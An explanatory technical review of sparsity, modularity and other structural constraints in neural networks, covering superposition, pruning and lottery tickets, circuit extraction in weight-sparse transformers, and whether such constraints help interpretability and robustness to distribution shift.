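# Sparsity and Structural Constraints in Deep Networks: Interpretability and Robustness to Distribution Shift

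## What are structural constraints, and what are they meant to achieve?

A structural constraint on a neural network restricts how its parts may connect or take part in a computation. The designer imposes it before or during training, for example by forbidding most connections, letting only a few units act on each input, splitting the network into separate parts, or making the final decision pass through a short list of named concepts. Some of these restrictions began as ways to save memory and computing time. Researchers have since come to hope that they will also make networks easier for people to inspect and less likely to fail when the data change.

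A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last gives a score for each label. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with blocks of ordinary units called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The "neurons" of a language model are usually the units inside its MLPs.

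Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and the training algorithm repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nothing in this procedure favours weights arranged in a way that people can follow. Many settings of the weights reach almost the same loss, and designers use regularisation to influence which of them training finds. Regularisation can be a penalty, in which case training minimises L(w) + λR(w), where L is the loss, R measures some property that the designer wants to discourage, and λ sets how heavily R counts. If R is the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, many weights shrink to zero or close to it. Regularisation can also be a restriction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one version that keeps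 only the largest weights in each weight matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero. Such a restriction cannot lower the best achievable training loss, because it only removes possible settings of the weights.

### Why a dense network is hard to read

In a dense network nearly all weights are nonzero. If each layer has 1,000 units, explaining one activation means tracing about 1,000 contributions from the layer before, each of which has about 1,000 contributions of its own. This might be manageable if every unit represented one recognisable thing, but many units appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, a well-known unit in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

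The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by letting them share units. For example, suppose a layer has two units, so its state is a point on a plane, and it must represent three features, A, B and C. Each feature is assigned an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart, so that A points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the layer's state is (1, 0). The next layer can test for a feature by measuring how far the state lies along that feature's arrow, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving exactly the right answer. When A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features come out at half strength. When all three are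 present, the arrows cancel and the state is the same as when no features are present.

Whether sharing units gives a lower error than ignoring a feature depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on about 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error with sharing is about 0.004. A layer that gave A and B a unit each and ignored C would have an average error of 0.05, more than twelve times as much. If each feature were present half the time, the average error would be 0.56 with sharing and 0.50 with C ignored. Sharing also makes the units harder to interpret. The first unit is at 1 for A and at −0.5 for either B or C, so its activation alone does not distinguish B from C.

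Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training finds such arrangements without help. They trained very small networks to squeeze made-up features into fewer dimensions and recover them. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest when all features were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. For a version without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

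Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Wᵢ is the arrow for feature i and Iᵢ its importance. The first sum falls as more features get an arrow of full length. The second, interference, rises whenever two arrows are not at right angles, and in a linear network it always makes extra features a bad bargain. The ReLU changes the balance because, when only one feature is present, negative interference costs nothing. "Sparse" here describes the data, in which each feature is rare, and not the network. Rare features are what makes sharing worthwhile in a network that has no constraint against it.

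Researchers dispute how much of this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues call superposition in language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and polysemantic units can have other causes. An online research note, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three. The simplest is rotation. A two-unit layer can represent two features at right angles, without superposition, but if the features don't line up with the units' axes, each unit responds to both features.

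Cammarata raised a broader objection in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay attributes the hard-to-interpret units in the early image model to ordinary flaws in its architecture. After standard improvements, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the units in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

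If that is right, the remaining obstacle to understanding a dense network is the number of parts active at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 activations per token, even if each one is clear. Structural constraints could therefore be useful even if superposition turned out to be rare.

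### Four families of constraint

Weight sparsity sets most connections between units to exactly zero. This should show which earlier units a given unit depends on, and therefore which connections produce a behaviour.

Activation sparsity limits how many units are active on any one input, regardless of how many connections the network has. This should reveal the few units that account for a particular answer.

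Modular designs divide the network into modules, groups of units with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it. In language models, the usual form is the mixture of experts, a layer made of many small networks (experts) and a router that runs only a few of them on each input. Modularity is meant to show what each part of the network does, but it does not necessarily do so by default. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that designers typically tune the router of a standard mixture to balance the load among experts, regardless of whether the inputs each expert receives share a meaning.

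The last family leaves most of the network dense and restricts only the final decision. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) divides such models into a backbone that turns the input into a hidden representation, a map from that representation to concepts people can name, and a second map from those concepts to the answer. This structure should show which concepts led to a decision, though not how the backbone arrived at them. Barez and colleagues class a predefined list of concepts as a semantic constraint because people choose the meanings in advance, whereas under sparsity or modularity the network's own features still have to be discovered. A concept bottleneck also restricts the wiring, since every path from input to answer has to pass through it.

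All four are alternatives to leaving the network dense and explaining it afterwards, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

The argument for building structure into a network is that people can then interpret it more easily. *NeurCAM* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2024), a paper on interpretable clustering, adopts three requirements from Murdoch et al. (2019): modularity, sparsity and simulability. A model is modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its decision separately from the rest. It is sparse if it has few nonzero parameters, and so few components to analyse. It is simulable if a person can work through its entire decision process in their head, which usually requires it to be both sparse and modular. Large networks are far from simulable as a whole, so most measures of interpretability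 test only parts of this ideal.

### Measuring how readable a network is

Circuit size is the measure closest to the idea of wiring. A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour of a network. To find one, researchers pick a narrow task, remove parts of the network (usually by fixing their activations at an average value) and look for the smallest remainder that still performs the task to a set standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable loss. A circuit is sufficient if the network can still perform the task with everything outside the circuit switched off, and necessary if the network fails the task when only the circuit is switched off. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains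 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Circuit size also doesn't show whether anyone can say what each part means. Compact circuits are not unique to constrained networks either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders.

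A second approach is to count the share of units that match a concept. Researchers show the network labelled examples, note which ones activate a unit strongly, and count the unit as matched if the overlap with some label passes a threshold. This method misses concepts that have no label, and the share depends on the threshold. Cammarata concedes that the 90% estimate similarly depends on how weak an activation still counts and on what one regards as "one thing". Matching also considers only what makes a unit fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to a model's output. They found one that adds the name John to answers on two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. An earlier machine-written summary of what makes that neuron fire does not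 mention John. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, which is far less mixing than firing patterns had suggested.

Automated descriptions can replace the fixed list of labels. One language model writes a sentence about what a unit does, and a second model uses only that sentence to predict the unit's behaviour on new text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Using a neuron's description, the judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off, putting back activations simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The first test is easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's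 subject, and the second simulates only strong activations. Describing every unit well would also not explain how the units combine.

The most direct test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's usefulness as the rate at which people correctly predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs with the explanation, minus the rate without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, and success on familiar inputs may not extend to unfamiliar ones. They can also fail to detect that an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not accurately describe what the network computes. A simple but wrong explanation may predict the model's behaviour well until the model receives an input for which the prediction is wrong.

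### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Each kind of shift has its own test, and a network can pass one test and fail another.

The mildest form of distribution shift is corrupted input, meaning the same sort of picture or text with noise, blur, bad lighting or typing errors added. Researchers apply a set of corruptions at several strengths and average the error over all of them. A larger shift occurs when the data come from a new domain, such as scans from a hospital that supplied no training data, or drawings when the model was trained on photographs. Researchers test this by measuring accuracy on a domain excluded from training.

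A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after a shift. For example, a training set might be half cows and half camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground would score 95% on new pictures drawn in the same way, but would get every cow on sand wrong. Because average accuracy hides this failure, researchers sort the test pictures into groups by label and background and report the accuracy on the worst group, which here is zero.

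Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input designed to make the model fail, and they are often too small for a person to notice. Robustness to them is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change within a size limit ε. Because that worst change is hard to find, an attack may fail only because it is weak, so testing with attacks can overstate robustness. Mathematical guarantees are conservative and can understate it.

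Any of these tests can rank networks differently depending on whether one reports the accuracy after the shift or the drop in accuracy. A network that falls from 72% to 66% loses less accuracy than one that falls from 90% to 70%, but is still less accurate on the shifted data. This matters especially for constrained networks, because a constraint often lowers accuracy before any shift occurs.

### Two claims, and why they can come apart

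The two claims are that structural constraints make networks easier to inspect and more robust. Testing either claim requires comparing the constrained network with a dense one of similar ability, because a less capable model is often simpler for that reason alone.

A constraint could make a network easier to interpret without making it more robust to distribution shift. Suppose training under a severe limit on connections leaves a cow classifier with a single strong path, from a unit that detects grass to the label "cow". The network is easy to interpret, but it fails to recognize cows on beaches. The limit may even have encouraged this failure, if grass was the feature that needed the fewest connections. A person who inspected the network could notice the fault and repair it, but the gain in robustness would then come from the repair.

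A network could also be robust without being interpretable. One that averages over thousands of slightly different cues may tolerate noise in any one of them and, for the same reason, be very hard to interpret. Training a dense network on corrupted images can make it more robust to corruption without making any of its units easier to interpret.

There is some reason to expect interpretability and robustness to be connected. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary evidence linking adversarial examples to superposition, in which features share units. Small changes to many of these features at once might add up to a large error, so a constraint that reduced the sharing might improve both interpretability and robustness. But this argument concerns adversarial perturbations, and the constraint would not protect against a shortcut that the network stores in a unit of its own.

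## How are networks made sparse, and does pruning make them easier to read?

Methods for making a network sparse differ in how they choose which connections to remove and whether they do so during training or afterwards. Experiments on interpretability have mainly used pruning, which removes weights from a network that has already learned its task. Most found that pruned networks are no easier to read than dense ones.

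### Penalties on the weights

The L1 penalty adds λΣ|wⱼ| to the loss. It pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever the weight's size, so small weights can get all the way there. Plain gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero without landing on it. To get exact zeros, the training algorithm can follow each step with soft thresholding:

S(w, t) = sign(w) · max(|w| − t, 0)

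Here t is λ times the step size. The formula gives the value v that minimises ½(v − w)² + t|v|. Moving v towards zero reduces the penalty at a constant rate, while the squared term rises faster the farther v gets from w. The minimum is therefore a distance t from w in the direction of zero, or at zero if w is within t of it. With t = 0.1, the weights 0.9, −0.3 and 0.05 become 0.8, −0.2 and 0.

A hard limit that keeps only the two largest weights gives 0.9, −0.3 and 0. It removes the same connection as soft thresholding but leaves the other two at full strength, whereas soft thresholding shrank the −0.3 by a third. A hard limit also sets the number of connections in advance, while under soft thresholding that number depends on the weights. If the third weight had been 0.25, soft thresholding would have kept all three connections, and the hard limit would still have removed one.

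Penalising the number of connections also discourages duplication, which matters for reading the network. Suppose two units carry the same signal, and a later unit must receive it at strength 0.9. The network can use one connection of weight 0.9 or two of weight 0.45. The L1 penalty is 0.9 either way. A penalty on squared weights, the most common kind, is lower for two connections (0.405 against 0.81). Of the three, only the penalty on the number of connections is lower for one.

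The L0 penalty is of this kind and adds λ for every nonzero weight. Gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, because a slight change in a weight usually leaves the count the same, and there are far too many combinations of weights to try them all. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, solved this by multiplying each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1. At each training step the algorithm draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

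s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second line stretches that range, for example to −0.1 to 1.1 (γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1), then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or 1. Each gate has its own α, which training adjusts along with the weights, and a larger α makes the gate more likely to be nonzero. The penalty is λ times the sum of the gates' probabilities of being nonzero. Each probability equals sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)), which is about 0.77 for the example range with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The probability changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can reduce the penalty. After training, a version of the formula without the random number fixes each gate's value.

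Scattered zeros seldom make a network faster. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that they gave little speedup and sometimes a slowdown, even in layers where more than 95% of the weights were zero. They therefore penalised whole groups of weights:

λ Σ₉ √(Σⱼ wⱼ²)

The inner sum runs over the weights in one group and the outer sum over the groups. If 0.9 and 0.05 form one group and −0.3 forms another, the equivalent of soft thresholding at 0.1 gives 0.80, 0.04 and −0.2. The 0.05 weight stays nonzero because it shares a group with 0.9. *ℓ₀ Regularized Structured Sparsity Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a version that also multiplies each group's term by the square root of the group's size, to treat large and small groups equally.

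In an image network, a group can be all the weights of one filter, a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. When all of a filter's weights reach zero, its output channel is empty and the next layer's connections to that channel become useless. In LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, Wen and colleagues cut the first filter layer from 20 filters to 5 and the second from 50 to 19, and the error rate went from 0.9% to 0.8%. The five filters left in the first layer detected pen strokes and looked smoother than the original 20. Group penalties can therefore reduce the number of units to read, which scattered zeros usually don't do.

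### Pruning and lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. A newer method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. If the inputs to the weights 0.9, −0.3 and 0.05 had typical sizes of 0.1, 1 and 10, the products would be 0.09, 0.3 and 0.5, and Wanda would remove the largest weight first. Pruning usually lowers accuracy, so researchers retrain the remaining weights.

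The lottery ticket procedure is a form of magnitude pruning that restarts this training from an early point:

1. Give a dense network random weights, train it for k steps and save a copy of the weights, Wₖ.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights. A mask m records a 1 for each weight that stays and a 0 for each that goes.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved values, which gives the network m ⊙ Wₖ (each saved weight times its entry in the mask), and train that network to the end.
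5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the network is sparse enough. After n rounds a share of 0.8ⁿ remains, or 16.8% after eight rounds.

In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) reset the weights to their original random values (k = 0). They hypothesized that a dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match its accuracy when trained alone from those values, in no more steps. In a small digit classifier, such subnetworks matched the dense network until only about 3% of the weights remained. With the same connections but new random weights, accuracy fell below the dense network's when about 21% of the weights remained. The pattern of connections alone therefore did not explain the result.

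The procedure failed on deeper networks until Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, "rewound" the weights to their values from slightly later in training instead of their initial values. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they removed 80% of the weights from the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50 and found subnetworks that matched the full network when rewound to epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They attribute this to stability, because two copies of a subnetwork trained from the very start can end up far apart if they see the data in different orders, and a short period of dense training reduces this sensitivity. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which replaced this paper, no longer calls rewound subnetworks "winning tickets" because their starting weights are not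 random.

### Keeping the network sparse during training

The lottery ticket procedure has to train a dense network first. Dynamic sparse training starts with a random sparse network and keeps the number of connections constant while changing which ones exist. In RigL, the method of Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, the algorithm pauses every 100 steps, removes some of the smallest weights and adds the same number of connections elsewhere. The share it replaces at step t is

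(a/2)(1 + cos(πt/T))

which starts at a = 0.3 and falls to zero at step T, about three quarters of the way through training. An older method, SET, adds new connections at random. RigL calculates the gradient for all the missing connections and adds those with the largest, because changing them would affect the loss fastest. Each new connection starts at zero and so does not disturb the network's output at first.

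Evci and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights set to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet was 70.6% with a fixed random pattern of zeros, 72.9% with SET and 74.6% with RigL, against 76.8% for the dense network. Training five times as long raised RigL's accuracy to 76.6%, but used slightly more computation than training the dense network for the normal length of time.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains language models with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, enforced in each weight matrix after every step. Training starts with a dense network and gradually tightens the limit until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The algorithm still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough to displace another. Because each unit connects to only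 a few others, spreading one concept across many units uses up scarce connections. Pruning does not discourage this spreading while the dense network is learning its concepts.

### Frankle and Bau's test

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, carried out the first direct test of whether pruning makes a network more interpretable. They considered that pruning might help by removing spare weights that obscure a simpler function, might hurt by forcing a smaller network to compress its concepts, or might make no difference until accuracy fell.

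They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three random starts and pruned each network with the lottery ticket procedure. Each round removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes and rewound the rest to their values from an early point in training. (The paper says "highest" magnitudes, which is a misprint.) This method removes connections but no units, so the number of units that could be interpretable stayed the same.

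They counted interpretable units with network dissection, which matches units to colours, textures, objects and scenes that people have labelled pixel by pixel in pictures. The method compares the areas where a unit's activation is in that unit's top 0.5% with the areas that carry each label. The unit counts as interpretable if its areas and a label's areas overlap on more than 5% of the total area they cover together.

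Among the 2,048 units that Frankle and Bau examined in the last group of layers, the number of interpretable units stayed level until 16.8% of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, starting at the same point as accuracy. The number of different concepts followed the same pattern, with objects and scenes more likely to disappear than simpler concepts such as colours. Pruning never raised either number above the dense network's.

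With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. This happened even though each round of pruning restarted training from nearly the beginning.

These results support the view that pruning makes no difference to interpretability until it damages the network. But the test could have missed a change in how much units mix concepts, because a unit that matches one label counts as interpretable even if it also responds to something unrelated. Frankle and Bau add that removing whole filters, or retraining differently, might give different results.

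### Do pruned networks use the same concepts and pixels?

A network could keep the same number of interpretable units and still reach its decisions differently. Chen et al. (2022) included interpretability in a broader study of sparse networks. Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, studied which concepts and pixels pruned networks rely on. They pruned classifiers of bird species and skin lesions in steps of 10%. For each version, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the label from concepts detectable in the network's internal representation, and listed the three concepts with the largest weights.

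Pruning changed the lists of top concepts. For the house sparrow, the dense network's top concepts were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. With 23% of the weights left, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced the last two. For malignant lesions, the list came to include a typical pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy. Heat maps of important pixels also spread from the bird to the background.

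However, pruning the bird classifier to about 28% of its weights cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 48%, so the new explanations may only describe a damaged network. The lists were also unstable under light pruning, with the removal of 10% of the weights replacing two of the three concepts for the white pelican.

In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) avoided the loss of accuracy by using an easier, ten-class task. Their ResNet-18 was 84.2% accurate before pruning and 84.0% after losing 70% of its weights. Removing 10–20% of the weights concentrated the heat maps on fewer pixels. From 30% onwards, the concepts they extracted for the parachute class began to mix parachutes with water and unrelated textures. This is some evidence that pruning can mix concepts together even when accuracy barely changes, but it comes from inspecting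 a single class by eye.

Pruning does not consistently improve heat maps in larger networks. In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each map fell on the labelled object. Accuracy and this score both improved at 15% sparsity in ResNet-18 and at 25.8% in ResNet-50, but no sparsity level improved both in a vision transformer (a transformer that processes patches of an image).

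Some interpretability measures may be unsuitable for comparing pruned networks. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) scored units in the image classifier GoogLeNet by how well example images indicate which other images will activate them. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was only 0.092, and networks with 0.1% accuracy could still score highly.

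### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran the most thorough test so far, pruning vision transformers with Wanda and with magnitude pruning and then training them further to recover accuracy. Zhang also gave an unpruned network the same extra training, to separate the effects of pruning and retraining. The comparison suggests that retraining, rather than pruning, made individual neurons less specific to a class. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the neurons most important to a class scored 0.853 at distinguishing it from other images in the original network, 0.791 after pruning 70% of the weights and retraining, and 0.773 after retraining alone.

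Zhang also extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes, holding all nodes (units and attention components) outside it at their average activations. A circuit that matches its network less closely can be smaller, so Zhang trimmed all the circuits to the same level of agreement before comparing sizes.

The dense network's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, and those of the four networks pruned with Wanda contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned circuits had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. The sixteenfold reduction in the sparsely trained language models was also measured in connections, so it is not directly comparable with Zhang's count of nodes. Pruning made the weights easier to divide into modules, but it did not make the circuits for different classes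 more separate.

Holding nodes at their averages may put pruned networks at a disadvantage, because pruned networks are more fragile. When Zhang did this to a random 10% of nodes, the dense network kept 76% of its accuracy and the networks pruned to 70% sparsity kept about half. Using activations from other images instead of averages removed the clear difference in circuit size at 90% sparsity but not at 70%. None of the alternative settings produced clearly smaller circuits in a pruned network.

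The same fragility can make heat maps look better than they are. A common test deletes the pixels a map ranks highest, and a steep fall in the network's confidence counts as a sign of a good map. Zhang found that pruned networks lost confidence quickly even when the pixels were deleted in random order. The maps beat random deletion by 0.18 in the dense network, but by only 0.01 at 90% sparsity. Suwal and colleagues used a similar test when they reported that pruning made heat maps more faithful, so fragility might explain part of that improvement.

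### What happens to sparse autoencoder features

Pruning can also affect existing explanations of a network. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on dense and pruned versions of small language models and counted how many features had a close match in both. Rare features were the most likely to have one. After Wanda pruning removed 30% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, 95.7% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones.

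The much higher survival rates may instead come from shared starting values. These comparisons use a single reference seed, so the two dictionaries may have begun with identical values. Rare features receive few updates in training and might match because neither copy has moved far from those values. Autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared fewer than 4% of their features.

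An autoencoder fitted to the dense model can also reproduce a pruned model's activations accurately when the pruned model no longer works, which makes the autoencoder seem more useful than it is. After Wanda removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, an existing autoencoder still reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the model's activations, down from 98.9%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 64 to 34,020.

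Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derived an upper limit on how much worse an existing autoencoder's reconstructions can become. It depends on the average squared change in a layer's output,

ε² = E[‖ΔW x‖²]

where ΔW is the change in the weights and x the layer's input. Magnitude pruning ignores x and so controls this quantity poorly. In their experiments it did more harm to existing autoencoders than Wanda did, and the middle layers were the most vulnerable. They also warn that an average score of 0.99 is compatible with 5% of features behaving wrongly. Anyone who prunes a model after interpreting it therefore needs to check the individual features again.

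### Why removing spare weights need not separate concepts

Pruning methods remove weights that have little effect on the network's output, which are not necessarily the weights that make a unit hard to interpret. Suppose a unit has a connection of 0.9 from a detector of cat faces, one of 0.8 from a detector of car fronts, and 50 connections of 0.05 from other units. Magnitude pruning removes the 50 weak connections and leaves a much simpler diagram, but the unit still responds to both cats and cars. Separating the two would require moving one of them, along with its outgoing connections, to another unit, which deleting weights cannot do.

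Retraining could move it, but doing so would do little to reduce the loss if later layers can already tell cats from cars. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) argues more generally that, without explicit regularisation, training does not push a network to confine a circuit to its own set of neurons.

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, observed this in very small networks that evaluate logical formulas, where one can read directly which parts of the formula each neuron detects. In one example, they kept 25% of the weights in the layer under study, rewound them and retrained. Accuracy was 96.3%, close to the dense network's 97.8%. Retraining moved one part of the formula from a neuron that detected several parts to a different neuron, but the first neuron still detected three.

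Constraints applied during training may work differently from pruning. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that penalising activations during training made units clearer and less polysemantic in almost all cases, though this is activation sparsity, not weight sparsity. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around a constraint, whereas pruning removes weights from an already organised computation. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this directly, but the main evidence so far comes from small language models.

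## Can a language model with few connections be read circuit by circuit?

A language model with few connections can be read circuit by circuit for some simple behaviours. Researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost every weight was zero, then drew complete diagrams of how these models perform tasks such as closing a string in computer code. Circuits found this way may not always describe what the full model does, and most of each model remains unread.

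Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report this work in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Gao explains why they restricted weights in an online note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Limiting activations still allows any feature to connect to any other, whereas setting weights to zero guarantees that most features do not interact. It also rules out "interference weights", connections that exist only as a side effect of features sharing units. However, the method requires training a new model, with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of similar ability. Gao considers this a downside but accepts it because weight sparsity makes the circuits so clean.

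### Training on a budget of connections

The models have nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and most have eight layers. Gao and colleagues trained them on Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated. After each training step, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This limit usually tightens over the first half of training, until the sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000. It also covers the tables that convert tokens into activations and back. A milder limit keeps only the largest quarter of activations at each point in the network and sets the rest to zero.

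The one dense component is a table of how likely each token is to follow each other token. It feeds directly into the output so that the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs. The table does little harm to interpretability because each entry concerns a single pair of tokens.

Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates that Louizos, Welling and Kingma designed for the L0 penalty. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, they often shut off all the weights, and the model could no longer learn.

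### Cutting a model down to a circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each entry in the list is a channel. Every attention layer and every MLP reads from this list and adds its results back to it. Gao and colleagues define a node as an MLP neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge as one nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

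They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to the two in different ways. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that can do the job:

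1. Give every node i a number τᵢ. If τᵢ is above zero, the node works as usual. Otherwise, fix its activation at its average over the training text.
2. Adjust these numbers to minimise (loss on the task) + c × (number of nodes still working), where c sets how heavily size counts. As with the L0 penalty, gradient descent cannot do this directly, so the algorithm substitutes the slope of a smooth sigmoid curve for that of the on/off switch.
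3. Search for the number of nodes that brings the loss on the task to 0.15.

A loss of 0.15 means the remaining circuit typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%. The same nodes stay on for every example and every token, so the circuit has to work for the whole task. The procedure rescales the final output scores but does not change the model's weights.

Gao and colleagues measured circuit size by the number of edges, averaged over the tasks. At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse models were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in dense models. The circuits were also necessary, since disabling one made performance on its task collapse.

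If the total number of weights is fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes circuits smaller but raises the model's loss on ordinary code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and lower loss. Each of its units has fewer connections, and there are more possible positions for them. Specifying which L out of N weights are nonzero takes roughly L log N bits, which grows with N even if L stays the same.

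Training on more text made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger, and so no easier to read. Limiting activations more tightly improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size at first, but worsened it beyond a certain point.

### The string-closing circuit

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple.

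All three rely on attention heads, which let a token collect information from earlier tokens. The current token supplies a query q, and each token j that it can look at supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The head's output is an average of the values, in which token j has the weight

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ)

Tokens whose keys match the query therefore count the most. In a plain-language account, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) breaks the string-closing circuit into four steps:

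1. One residual channel carries a signal for a single quotation mark, and another carries a signal for a double one.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these signals. One is positive for both marks, so it detects any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head picks out the opening mark and ignores the text after it.
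4. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

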